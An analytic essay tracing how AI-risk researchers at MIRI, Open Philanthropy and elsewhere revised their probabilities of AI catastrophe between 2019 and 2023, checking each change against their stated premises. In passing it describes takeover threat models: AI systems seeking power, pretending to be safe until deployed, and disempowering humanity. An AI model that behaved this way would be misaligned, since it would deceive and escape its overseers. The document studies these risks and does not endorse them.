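A plurality is the largest group, and may be less than half. With votes weighted by influence, Yudkowsky and Soares alone might have made up most of the plurality.

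Bensinger showed that staff disagreed by listing the five MIRI answers to the misalignment question in his May 2021 survey: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The mean was 80%, but three respondents put the chance of avoiding the outcome at roughly one in three, and two put it at 4% or less. In log odds, the gap between 66% and 98% is nearly five bits, about the same as between 50% and 96%. Bensinger warned that, with only five answers, the full team might be much more or much less pessimistic. Shlegeris had given 50% while at MIRI in 2020, so views there had recently been even more varied.

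One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote under the post that most people working full-time on alignment had far lower estimates of catastrophe than Yudkowsky did. The same colleague was reluctant to recommend the "dignity" framing to everyone, because people's minds work differently.

Bensinger also wrote that he did not think the range of views at MIRI had changed much in the year since the survey. He worked there and had run the survey, but he was not reporting results from a second one. If he was right, MIRI's staff did not become much more pessimistic between May 2021 and April 2022, the period in which the institute released its bleakest statements.

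One reader complained that MIRI was publishing an extreme estimate without explaining its reasoning or how its views had changed. Bensinger answered that MIRI had said similar things in public several times, and that it had released its long chat logs to make the reasoning clearer. He also objected to holding alarming estimates to a higher standard than reassuring ones. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about reasoning, but it leaves out when Yudkowsky's view changed.

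### Soares's odds in July 2022

That summer, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) put the probability of ruin from AGI "in our lifetimes" above 90%. The figure covers only misalignment. He left out misuse because he thought a world capable of solving everything else would probably handle that too. His unconditional estimate was also above 90%, even after allowing for ways around the problem, such as somebody emulating a human brain on a computer before anyone builds AGI.

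He was partly trying to correct a misunderstanding. Several people had recently told him they thought he was arguing that the chance of ruin was small but worth worrying about because so much was at stake. They had missed or forgotten the 5% figure in the Financial Times, and apparently Yudkowsky's post as well.

He argues that survival requires many things to go right, while one failure may be enough for ruin. The world needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers need to solve the technical problems before they have a real AGI to study, and the organisation that builds it needs to recognise a real solution and keep the technology from leaking. If each condition had an independent 40% chance, the probability of all three holding would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 40%.

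Soares accepted that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Adding more conditions therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His very high estimate of catastrophe thus depends mostly on how incompetent he thinks humanity is, and he cited the American government's response to Covid as evidence. One commenter objected that he had simply assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another thought he had neglected the possibility that AGI is much further off or arrives slowly.

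The evidence from Covid had emerged since 2014, but Soares's estimate was no higher than the one the Financial Times had reported. He had also assigned probabilities to the premises of Carlsmith's report, which multiplied out to 77%. That figure isn't a lower baseline, because it addressed a narrower question and he considered it too low.

### A change of mind, more candour, or a hope that failed

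The statements fit three explanations: MIRI's leaders changed their minds, they started saying openly what they had long believed, or they had pinned their hopes on MIRI's own research and lost them when it failed. The table shows which explanations fit the evidence for each person.

| Who | Earlier view | View in 2021–2022 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About 50% survival at some undated time | Survival close to 0%, with no exact figure | By November 2021; start unknown |
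| Soares | 5% chance of sufficient safeguards (2014), then a double-digit chance of success after January 2015 | Above 90% chance of ruin (July 2022) | Became more pessimistic some time after the 2015 conference |
| Bensinger | No figure of his own in these statements | No figure of his own in these statements | Cannot be dated |
| Five MIRI survey respondents | No earlier answers | 66% to 98% (May 2021) | Little change by April 2022, in Bensinger's judgement |

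Greater candour best explains the timing of the public statements. In the April post, Yudkowsky writes that he had tried for a while to follow the rule of not panicking people, that it had not worked, and that there were no longer any plans for a panic to disrupt. In effect, he was saying that he had been holding back. Bensinger similarly guessed that the post appeared when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had become less sure which actions would help, and had come to believe that survival was more likely if the wider community talked more honestly.

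But candour can't be the whole explanation, because Bensinger's guess also included a change of belief. He said the two men had gone over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". This suggests that they lost hope gradually rather than suddenly in 2021. It's also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 50%, unless that figure dates from well before the April post or "quite gloomy" can describe an even chance of survival.

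The failed research could have lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of survival a lot even if his view of the rest of the field hadn't changed. Suppose he had given MIRI's research a 50% chance of working, with survival at 90% if it worked and 5% if it didn't. His overall estimate would have been 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 47.5%, and it would have dropped to 5% once the research failed. The timing also fits, since the admission of failure came eleven months before he called the situation "incredibly grim".

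The example works only if he started with high hopes for the research. If he had given it only a 10% chance, still "medium" in the old sense, his estimate would have started at 13.5% and dropped to the same 5%. None of his statements gives the chance he actually assigned. Yudkowsky says in a later TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*) that he considers himself to have failed, but he is talking about his whole attempt to get the field started early enough.

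This explanation fits Soares less well. He gave his 5% estimate three years before the research began, and his reasons for losing hope after 2015 were about politics and people. The failure may have removed one of his remaining hopes, but he was already very pessimistic before he had that hope.

One critic argued that MIRI had long believed its own approach was the only serious one, which helped explain why its leaders thought everybody was doomed when that approach failed. The critic agreed that current alignment proposals had problems, but did not see how that made the situation hopeless. Another commenter replied that people tend to hold views that favor their own work, including people who think alignment will be easy, and that MIRI deserved some credit for admitting failure and changing direction. Both have a point. MIRI's failure is evidence that humanity will fail only to the extent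 that Yudkowsky's case against everybody else's research is sound, and Christiano and many others rejected that case.

Soares mostly restated an old belief after a more hopeful interval. Yudkowsky probably did become much more pessimistic, plausibly in part because the research failed, but the change seems to have come before he started saying so plainly. The other staff are harder to judge, but nothing suggests that their views changed much in 2021 and 2022.

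### Where they stand now

An estimate of catastrophe combines the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system with the chance of disaster if they do, and MIRI's later statements treat the two separately. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its main priority was now public communication and policy. It had grown more pessimistic about alignment, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of frontier AI for a very long time. These changes push the overall estimate in opposite directions. For example, if somebody is certain to build such a system and the chance of disaster is then 95%, the overall risk is 95%. If the chance of disaster rises to 98% but the chance that somebody builds the system falls to 80%, the overall risk falls to about 78%.

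The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim of this kind. It is about as confident as it could be, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. Soares was still giving talks about the book in February 2026, when Aaronson (2026) hosted one at the University of Texas at Austin.

In August 2025 Yudkowsky asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections. He argued that the risk depends on what people do about it, so a single number is less useful than one for each course of action. He added that people with the same number can have completely different ideas of what will happen, and that most have had no training in giving calibrated probabilities. He also thought the figure had become a marker of identity, like a star sign. He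 wrote that his own intuitions were rough log odds and that he did not force his mind to express them as numbers. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Someone replied that the fashion for p(doom) was a predictable result of the April 2022 post. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changing the log odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. That is true, but the post also called survival "unattainable", from which readers could reasonably infer a number. Other commenters thought he was wrong to object, and one found it strange to have such strong opinions about AI takeover but avoid giving a bottom-line probability.

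He has been reluctant to give a number since at least the 2013 discussion, so the "almost 100%" next to his name in lists of estimates is other people's interpretation of his words. It is fair to say he considers catastrophe nearly certain, but his statements are too imprecise to show whether he has become more or less pessimistic since April 2022.

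## Open Philanthropy analysts: a doubled estimate and shorter timelines

Open Philanthropy's analysts wrote down more of their estimates than MIRI's leaders, who left few numbers that can be compared across years. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he put it above 10%, which counts as a raised estimate because he was answering the same question. His colleagues Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky also made well-known statements in 2022, but Cotra's figures were about when powerful AI would arrive, and Karnofsky gave a range with no earlier figure to compare it with.

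### How Carlsmith reached 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the case for worry into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough for them to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

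| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
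| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But he asked only whether a system would seek power in the circumstances it actually met, and developers could limit both those circumstances and the system's abilities. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary tests would expose many faults before release, and that 50 years was a long time to make progress. A system might pretend to be safe until it was deployed, but he was unsure how common that would be, especially with people watching for it.

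The other 40% was his probability that serious damage would lead to complete loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents had led countries to cut back on nuclear power. He still thought things would look dire by then.

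His other doubts were smaller. On incentives, he left a 20% chance for a world where collections of specialised tools do most of the work and nobody needs a single system that plans. The 65% for arrival was his own forecast, based partly on other Open Philanthropy research.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of curiosity. He also tried to allow for two general reasons for doubt. Very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

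He was unsure of the result. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, he explained that low inputs gave about 0.1% and high inputs about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A later answer of 8% would therefore have been little evidence that his view had changed, and an answer above 10% is only just outside that range.

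### Bensinger's objection

Bensinger replied under the post that 5% was far too low. It meant being 95% confident that there would be no catastrophe, and he thought the world already looked headed for one unless there was some exciting surprise. He asked what evidence could raise the estimate above 6% if the current evidence could not. He argued that if a catastrophe really was coming, a long and careful study should not end in 94% confidence that it wasn't.

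He suspected that the method was at fault because it invited what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. When people break an event into many steps, they tend to give every step a middling probability and fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had already come true. Six steps at 60% each multiply to only 4.7%, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have arrived at almost exactly Carlsmith's answer.

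Carlsmith accepted the danger but answered that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to be true. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, but this is a weak check because he chose the new probabilities to agree with the old ones. Rohin Shah's estimate is a slightly better check. The Alignment Newsletter reports that he filled in probabilities for the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. But Shah used the same premises, so a fault in the method would affect both estimates.

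Another commenter disputed Bensinger's starting point, arguing that "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" don't start out equally likely when the event is as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them, because most events that specific never occur. The commenter said this one is worth considering because of an argument, so its probability depends on how good the argument is. Carlsmith made a similar point with an imaginary forecaster, Bob, who has been wrong 99 times out of 100. People should doubt Bob's next prediction even if it turns out to be right.

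Bensinger put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated fields were about as opaque as the systems of 2020, and if nothing had already upended the world order. He thought both conditions were likely but had no overall estimate that felt as stable to him.

### The charge of understatement

What moved Bensinger to comment was a wider worry about effective altruism, the movement for doing good through evidence and reasoning to which Open Philanthropy belonged. He thought its members had a record of publishing figures that were too low. He gave several examples:

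- Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Readers learned the lowest figure that he would defend and nothing about his actual estimate.
- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% in 2017, when Bensinger believed that most specialists would have gone above 10%.
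- Christiano phrased a 2019 draft in a way that led journalists to think that a sudden or violent takeover was unlikely.

Bensinger blamed the fear of looking like a crackpot for low estimates, though he did not know whether it had affected Carlsmith. Each decision to name a lower figure may seem sensible at the time, but together these decisions give everyone a skewed idea of what the field believes.

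Carlsmith replied that it can be prudent to focus on the high end of the range when deciding what to work on, but that people giving a best guess can err by exaggerating the risk out of caution or by playing it down to seem respectable. He had tried to avoid both errors. He also doubted Bensinger's claim about specialists, which did not match what he had heard from the researchers he consulted outside MIRI.

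Bensinger's survey of May 2021 grew out of this exchange. Fewer researchers gave estimates above 10% than he had forecast, so Carlsmith was right to doubt the forecast. But Carlsmith's 5% was still below the median answers, even outside MIRI, although neither survey question had a deadline and both covered more than power-seeking.

The survey can't show which side was closer to the truth, because people who think a catastrophe is likely are more inclined to work on preventing it. One commenter argued that readers should correct for this by lowering the field's average estimate, but acknowledged that the correction might go the other way if people who join early are quicker to notice danger.

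### From 5% to more than 10%

In a note added to his report in May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now above 10%. He wrote that the probabilities behind it had shifted, but did not list new ones. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of the argument, likewise adds only that he no longer fully endorses the old ones. "Above 10%" is also a lower bound that could mean 11% or 30%, the kind of figure Bensinger had complained about.

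Carlsmith explained the change in a 2023 essay about how people should expect their beliefs about AI to move. Fairly quickly after releasing the report, he had noticed what his 5% implied when he set it beside his 65% for the arrival of APS systems:

0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.08

He was predicting that on the day such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. But when he pictured that day, with one machine or billions of them surpassing people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% scared.

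He attributed the mistake to the risk feeling distant. He had first heard about AI risk in 2013 and had come to find the arguments strong, but they never felt real to him, and he used to take that as a sign that they might be wrong. By 2023 he gave that sign less weight. He compared himself to a young man setting off for war who would agree, if asked, that the trenches will be terrible, but who doesn't yet feel it.

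According to the essay, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because otherwise they should change it now. It follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double. Suppose Carlsmith had given a 60% chance to going from 5% to 10% or more. The average of his expected future estimates would then have been at least 0.60 × 10% = 6%, so he should already have been at 6% or higher. By his own standards, the doubling should have somewhat surprised him. He asked himself whether he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify it. He answered "maybe", but preferred the simpler possibility that he had just been wrong.

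That account is fairly convincing, partly because it doesn't flatter him. The dates also rule out ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made many other people more worried but appeared after May 2022. If "fairly quickly" is accurate, he had probably also changed his mind before MIRI published its bleakest statements. Carlsmith does not credit Bensinger in the essay, although Bensinger's complaint that 95% was an awful lot of confidence is close to what Carlsmith came to think about his own 92%. The exchange may have helped change his mind, but nothing in the essay confirms it.

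Carlsmith concedes that trusting his future fear is a judgement call. He trusts it because his later self will have seen far more of the technology. Someone with a phobia of flying, by contrast, knows they will be frightened on the plane but should not raise their estimate of a crash because of it. A reader who thinks Carlsmith's fear is more like the phobia could reasonably have stayed at 5%.

### Whether shorter timelines could explain the rise

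Many people in the field came to expect powerful AI sooner during these years, so an obvious rival explanation is that Carlsmith did too. His premises make this easy to test. Leaving aside arrival, the other five multiply to the chance of catastrophe given that APS systems are possible:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

Multiplying this by different chances of arrival by 2070 gives the overall estimate:

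- At 65%, his original figure, the estimate is 5.1%.
- At 85%, it is 6.7%.
- At 100%, it is 7.9%.

Even if he had been certain that APS systems would arrive, his other probabilities would have put the estimate at 7.9%, short of 10%, so he must have changed some of them as well. If he kept the probability of arrival at 65%, the 7.9% had to rise to more than 15.4%, nearly double. If he raised the probability of arrival to 85%, the 7.9% still had to rise to about 11.8%.

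It wouldn't have taken a dramatic change on any one point. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four middle premises, and leaving arrival and the last premise alone, is enough:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 10.4%

Moving from 40% to 50% on whether safe systems are much harder to build would seem like a small change, but four shifts of that size in the same direction double the final estimate. This is one reason to treat such a doubling as less significant than it sounds, and also a reason not to have put much trust in the original 5%.

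The test is not conclusive. If we include Carlsmith's extra two percentage points for other scenarios, he started at about 7.1%, and raising the probability that APS systems arrive by 2070 above roughly 91% would take him past 10% without any other change. An earlier arrival date could also have raised his other probabilities. If APS systems come in 2035 rather than 2065, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe, and more can go wrong before 2070. Carlsmith had counted the 50 years available as a reason for hope. But he did not mention an earlier date when he explained the change in his estimate, and his explanation concerns how dangerous the systems would be once they existed.

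The essay includes an example that fits this arithmetic, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If they learn that there is a waterfall, the risk rises to 10%. They could have predicted that rise, and they have learned nothing about the waterfall's size. In Carlsmith's case, the predictable part would have raised his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9% at most. To go above 10%, he also had to think that the danger itself was greater, the equivalent of a bigger waterfall.

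### Cotra's timelines

Ajeya Cotra was Open Philanthropy's main forecaster of when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. The result could be good or bad under this definition, so a probability of transformative AI is not an estimate of catastrophe, although people often discuss the two together.

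Her 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published on 3 August of that year, brought her dates forward:

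| | Cotra's view in 2020 | Cotra's view in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |

She now also gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. She had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do to count as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. None of these reasons to expect AI sooner is a reason to think it will be harder to align.

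How much such a change affects a catastrophe estimate depends on the deadline. Suppose someone accepts Cotra's dates and always gives a 10% chance that catastrophe would quickly follow the arrival of transformative AI. Their estimate for 2036 more than doubles, from 1.5% to 3.5%, while their estimate for 2050 rises from 5% to 6%. If they also think transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, their estimate with no deadline stays at 10%.

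Cotra did write about the danger itself in July 2022, a few weeks before the update. She argued that the easiest path to transformative AI leads by default to an AI takeover unless people take specific countermeasures. Her claim is conditional, though it sounds at least as alarming as anything in Carlsmith's report. Someone who expects developers to take the countermeasures, and gives those measures a 90% chance of working, can accept her whole argument and still put the chance of takeover near 10%. Her statements from 2020 to 2022 described here include no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so they can't show that hers rose.

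People can also expect AI very soon without being very pessimistic about it. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which Yudkowsky posted in December 2025, recalled that Toby Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away. In 2020, Ord published a 10% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI. Another commenter had asked eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their median dates, also in 2017. Their answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. Cotra's change in 2022 brought her closer to what some of her Oxford colleagues had thought five years earlier.

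### Karnofsky's range

Holden Karnofsky, a former executive director of the foundation, was more senior than either of them. His 2016 statement about a 10% chance within 20 years concerned timelines, so it can't serve as an earlier catastrophe estimate. In late 2022 he addressed the risk directly. The replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quote him as having little sympathy for anyone highly confident either way about AI takeover, meaning odds "under 10% or over 90%".

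These are the limits of what Karnofsky found reasonable, and his own estimate could have been anywhere between them. By March 2023, people were attributing a 50% estimate to him, but for a question only somewhat related to catastrophe. The lower limit is more informative. A year and a half before Karnofsky wrote, his foundation had released Carlsmith's report, which estimated the risk at about 5%. That would have been below the limit, although Carlsmith's question was narrower and had a deadline. By the time Karnofsky wrote, Carlsmith's estimate was no longer below it.

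The commenter who quoted this passage guessed that Karnofsky had privately believed it for some time before publishing it. If so, he may not have changed his mind in 2022. The only later change on record is downward. In December 2025 someone replying to Yudkowsky, apparently Karnofsky, wrote that the top of a similar range today would be lower, perhaps around 50%, but was not specific about the bottom.

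### What the foundation's staff believed in private

In the December 2025 post, Yudkowsky repeated the charge of understatement more strongly. He treated Cotra's median of 30 years and Carlsmith's 5% as typical of Open Philanthropy's thinking, and accused the foundation of promoting both at the expense of saner views. He recalled its staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative and that MIRI should engage with those views if it wanted funding. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought the risk greater, had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT.

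Several people who had worked at or near the foundation disagreed. One had thought at the time that Carlsmith's report was "silly", and believed that most of the staff making grants because of AI risk had higher estimates than he did. Another wrote that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at worlds with more than a 10% risk or less than 30 years to go. But the same person explained that many staff also thought grants could do the most good in those worlds, which makes the spending weaker evidence of what they believed. A funder can spend most of its money on a scenario it thinks is only 20% likely. Cotra herself ran the foundation's technical safety grants in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, but that was after the period in dispute.

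One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation, who took short timelines seriously but did not want anyone to repeat this. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. Bensinger had described a different motive for keeping quiet, the fear of looking like a crackpot. The commenter's recollection also concerns timelines rather than the probability of catastrophe.

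Ordinary delay explains some of the rest. The foundation's long reports typically took more than a year, including a slow final round of expert review. The basic argument of Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might go from useful to overwhelming was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a colleague who had worked on the model confirmed. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, so it could look like a reaction to it. Open Philanthropy's publication dates are therefore a poor guide to when its analysts formed their beliefs, and Carlsmith's 5% may already have been somewhat old when it appeared.

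These are all recollections from years later, by people with a reputation to defend or a grievance to press, and nobody in the exchange cited a dated catastrophe estimate from the grantmaking staff. If the commenter who called the report silly is right about Carlsmith's colleagues, he was an outlier in 2021, and doubling his estimate brought him closer to them. The foundation's public number would then have risen much more than its staff's opinion did. Carlsmith's own explanation doesn't support the idea that he had lowered his figure to look respectable. He thought he had believed the 5% and had been wrong.

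## Prosaic alignment researchers outside the large laboratories

Paul Christiano estimated the risk from misaligned AI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and his answers are too close together to show a clear rise. In 2021 he said the pandemic had made him more pessimistic, but he hadn't worked out by how much. Other prosaic researchers outside the big AI companies left much thinner records. None of their figures described here shows a rise in 2021 or 2022, and some people in and around the field became more hopeful.

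### Christiano's 10% in 2019

Christiano still worked at OpenAI when he gave the first of these estimates. He left in early 2021, mainly to do more theoretical work.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from 13 August 2019, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. When asked what he meant, he said he had made the number up. He thought the true figure was below 50% and, if AI came soon, above 10%. He expected everyone at MIRI to give a higher figure and nearly everyone else in the world to give a lower one.

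Christiano's 10% estimate covered only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He said this left out most of the things people normally worry about, but he still considered 10% a lot. He thought good preparation might halve it, and that one extra researcher could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value.

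He started from a low estimate because few problems can reduce the future's value by a tenth. If a hundred problems each did so, only about 0.003% of the value would be left (0.9 to the power of 100). He then weighed the arguments for danger against several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem. If there is one, people might cope with it by trial and error, solve it on paper beforehand, or refuse to build systems that would destroy what they value. Even a misaligned AI might not be so bad.

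He put numbers on two of these. He thought the odds were about two to one that a non-trivial problem exists, and that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper in advance. If the two are independent, the chance of a real problem with no solution on paper is at most:

0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44

Getting from 44% to 10% requires the other saving throws to remove more than three-quarters of the remaining risk. Much of his optimism therefore depended on people muddling through or holding back, and he gave no figures for either. He acknowledged that the saving throws are correlated, since a civilisation that fails at the technical work is more likely to fail at coordination. But he thought strength in one area could make up for weakness in another.

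Some readers of Rohin Shah's summary of the interview found the low starting point odd. One imagined that AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war would each ruin the future if nobody worked on them. Fixing only one would then achieve nothing, though each would still be as dangerous as it looked. Christiano's argument limits how many large losses there can be if the future is still to be worth much, but it doesn't show that the future will be.

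### What he said in 2021 and 2022

The only explicit change of mind was Christiano's. In *AMA*, an online "ask me anything" session that ran from 30 April to 1 May 2021, he called the world's response to Covid "a significant negative update". He had thought there was a moderate chance that humanity would show exceptional competence once a problem was doing huge economic damage and had people's attention, but the response to Covid had not shown it. He now thought it somewhat more likely that an AI disaster would unfold slowly while everyone watched and shouted about it, and this raised his total probability of doom. He had not worked out how big the change should be.

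His other answers in that session don't all point the same way:

- He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff. He put the chance that the world economy would start doubling within a single year before it had finished a four-year doubling at perhaps 25%.
- He was slightly less hopeful about verification, meaning methods for proving that a neural network will never behave unacceptably. In 2019 it had been one of his reasons for optimism.
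- He gave even odds that researchers could develop an algorithm that looks on paper as though it should align powerful systems. In 2019 he had put the chance of a solution on paper at one in three or better, so he was no less hopeful about this. He believed that most people around him thought it unlikely.

His December answer to Filan, a loss of 10% or 20%, is the best available comparison with 2019 because the question was almost the same. The new range starts at the old figure and extends upwards, which is consistent with the pandemic having added a few percentage points to his estimate. But he might also have given a range instead of a single figure without having changed his view.

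His timelines did not change much that year. In the spring he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and a median date of 2065, using a world economy that doubles every four years as the threshold. In December he told Filan there was a 25% chance that AI would let people get twice as much done within 20 years, and a 50% chance within 40. He also said in the spring that 2065 probably didn't match an answer he had given earlier in the same session, but he left both in to show readers how stable his numbers were.

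Christiano gave no overall figure in his main statements of 2022. In June he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems had "a good chance" of disempowering humanity, which could mean 15% or 50%. In December he had a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, who was much more pessimistic. Christiano predicted that AI companies would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also expected concern about the risk to delay development by a year or two, even in a typical bad scenario. He thought it more likely than not that if systems learned to behave well only as a means to their own ends, researchers could study this in the laboratory first. As in 2019, he took the danger seriously but thought it might be manageable.

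### The list of April 2023

Many people had asked Christiano for his probability of a really bad outcome, so in April 2023 he published separate answers to several versions of the question. He uses "powerful AI" there to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
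| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% some other failure, such as a permanent dystopia |

These estimates account for the efforts he expected people to make to avoid a takeover. When readers asked about a world without such efforts, he put the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 50%, rather than 15%. If nobody ever made such an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely.

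He still wasn't convinced that alignment is bound to be hard. He wrote that he had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the problem was real and difficult to fix. He told one much more pessimistic reader that anyone sure of the difficulty could reasonably double his takeover estimates.

### Why 46% is not a rise from 20%

Only a month before, in March 2023, a widely read blog post had given Christiano's estimate as 10–20%. The 46% covers a much wider range of outcomes, including 24 percentage points for disasters without an AI takeover, which his earlier figures left out. The 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build is the closest match to the earlier question, and Christiano also described it as the only number on the list related to his day job. It is doubtful whether the 7% for later systems also matches. In 2019 he had defined success as leaving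 the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built it, so a failure by that generation arguably fell outside the question.

If a takeover destroys 90% of the future's value on average, the takeover probabilities convert to these expected losses:

- 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5% for systems that humans build;
- 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 20% for all takeovers.

Both fit the 10–20% of December 2021.

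Christiano would probably have given a high answer to the wider question in 2021 as well. He told Filan that misalignment accounted for only a minority of humanity's failure to reach its potential, so if misalignment cost 10–20% of that potential, the total loss had to be more than 20–40%. That total included causes unrelated to AI, so it doesn't match the 46% exactly. But in the spring session he also guessed that global catastrophes generally do less harm than pressures that slowly change what humanity wants in ways it would not endorse on reflection. Many of the failures in the extra 15% are of this kind, such as people "driving ourselves crazy" or making unwise commitments.

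Christiano had talked less about these other dangers, so the total surprised people. One commenter, who put the same outcome at 80–90%, had assumed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%.

### How large a change would be visible

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. He advised against deferring to his 15%, and more firmly against deferring to the rest. When a reader noted that only some of his figures had a ten-year limit, Christiano replied that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough for the distinction.

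This instability sets a limit on what his record can show. A probability of 33% means odds of about 1 to 2, and 66% means odds of about 2 to 1, so on any given day he might double or halve the odds that he would give on an average day. If his smaller estimates are equally unstable, which he didn't say, each of them stands for a range:

- an estimate of 10% could have come out anywhere from about 5% to 18%;
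- an estimate of 15% could have come out anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

Those ranges mostly overlap. If his first estimate was 10%, a later one would have to be above about 31% for the two ranges not to overlap. Nothing he said about misalignment comes near that. His figures therefore rule out a very large rise, but his real estimate could have gone from 10% to 20% without the numbers showing it.

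By the same standard, Carlsmith's move from 5% to just over 10% would be too small to detect if he had not explained it. Christiano's own description is also more informative than his figures. He said in April 2021 that Covid had made him somewhat more pessimistic. MIRI released its bleak discussion with Yudkowsky seven months later, so that discussion can't have been the cause.

The similarity of his figures may also make him look steadier than he was. He admitted in 2019 that he sometimes anchors on his earlier answers. He joked that if an interviewer told him he had once said 85%, he would answer that it was more like 82%. Someone who remembers saying 10% may keep giving a similar figure after the reasons have changed. But he also said that his views varied from day to day more because of inconsistency than because he had really changed his mind.

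### Others with only one figure, or none

Buck Shlegeris gave an estimate of 50% in 2020, while he was at MIRI. He later moved to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the safety of systems built with current methods. Without a second estimate on a comparable question, it is unclear whether he changed his mind.

Evan Hubinger is hard to place in any one group because he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. He is known for his work on how training could produce a system with goals of its own. People still cite him for that worry, but it comes without a probability, so it can't show whether his estimate of catastrophe rose or fell.

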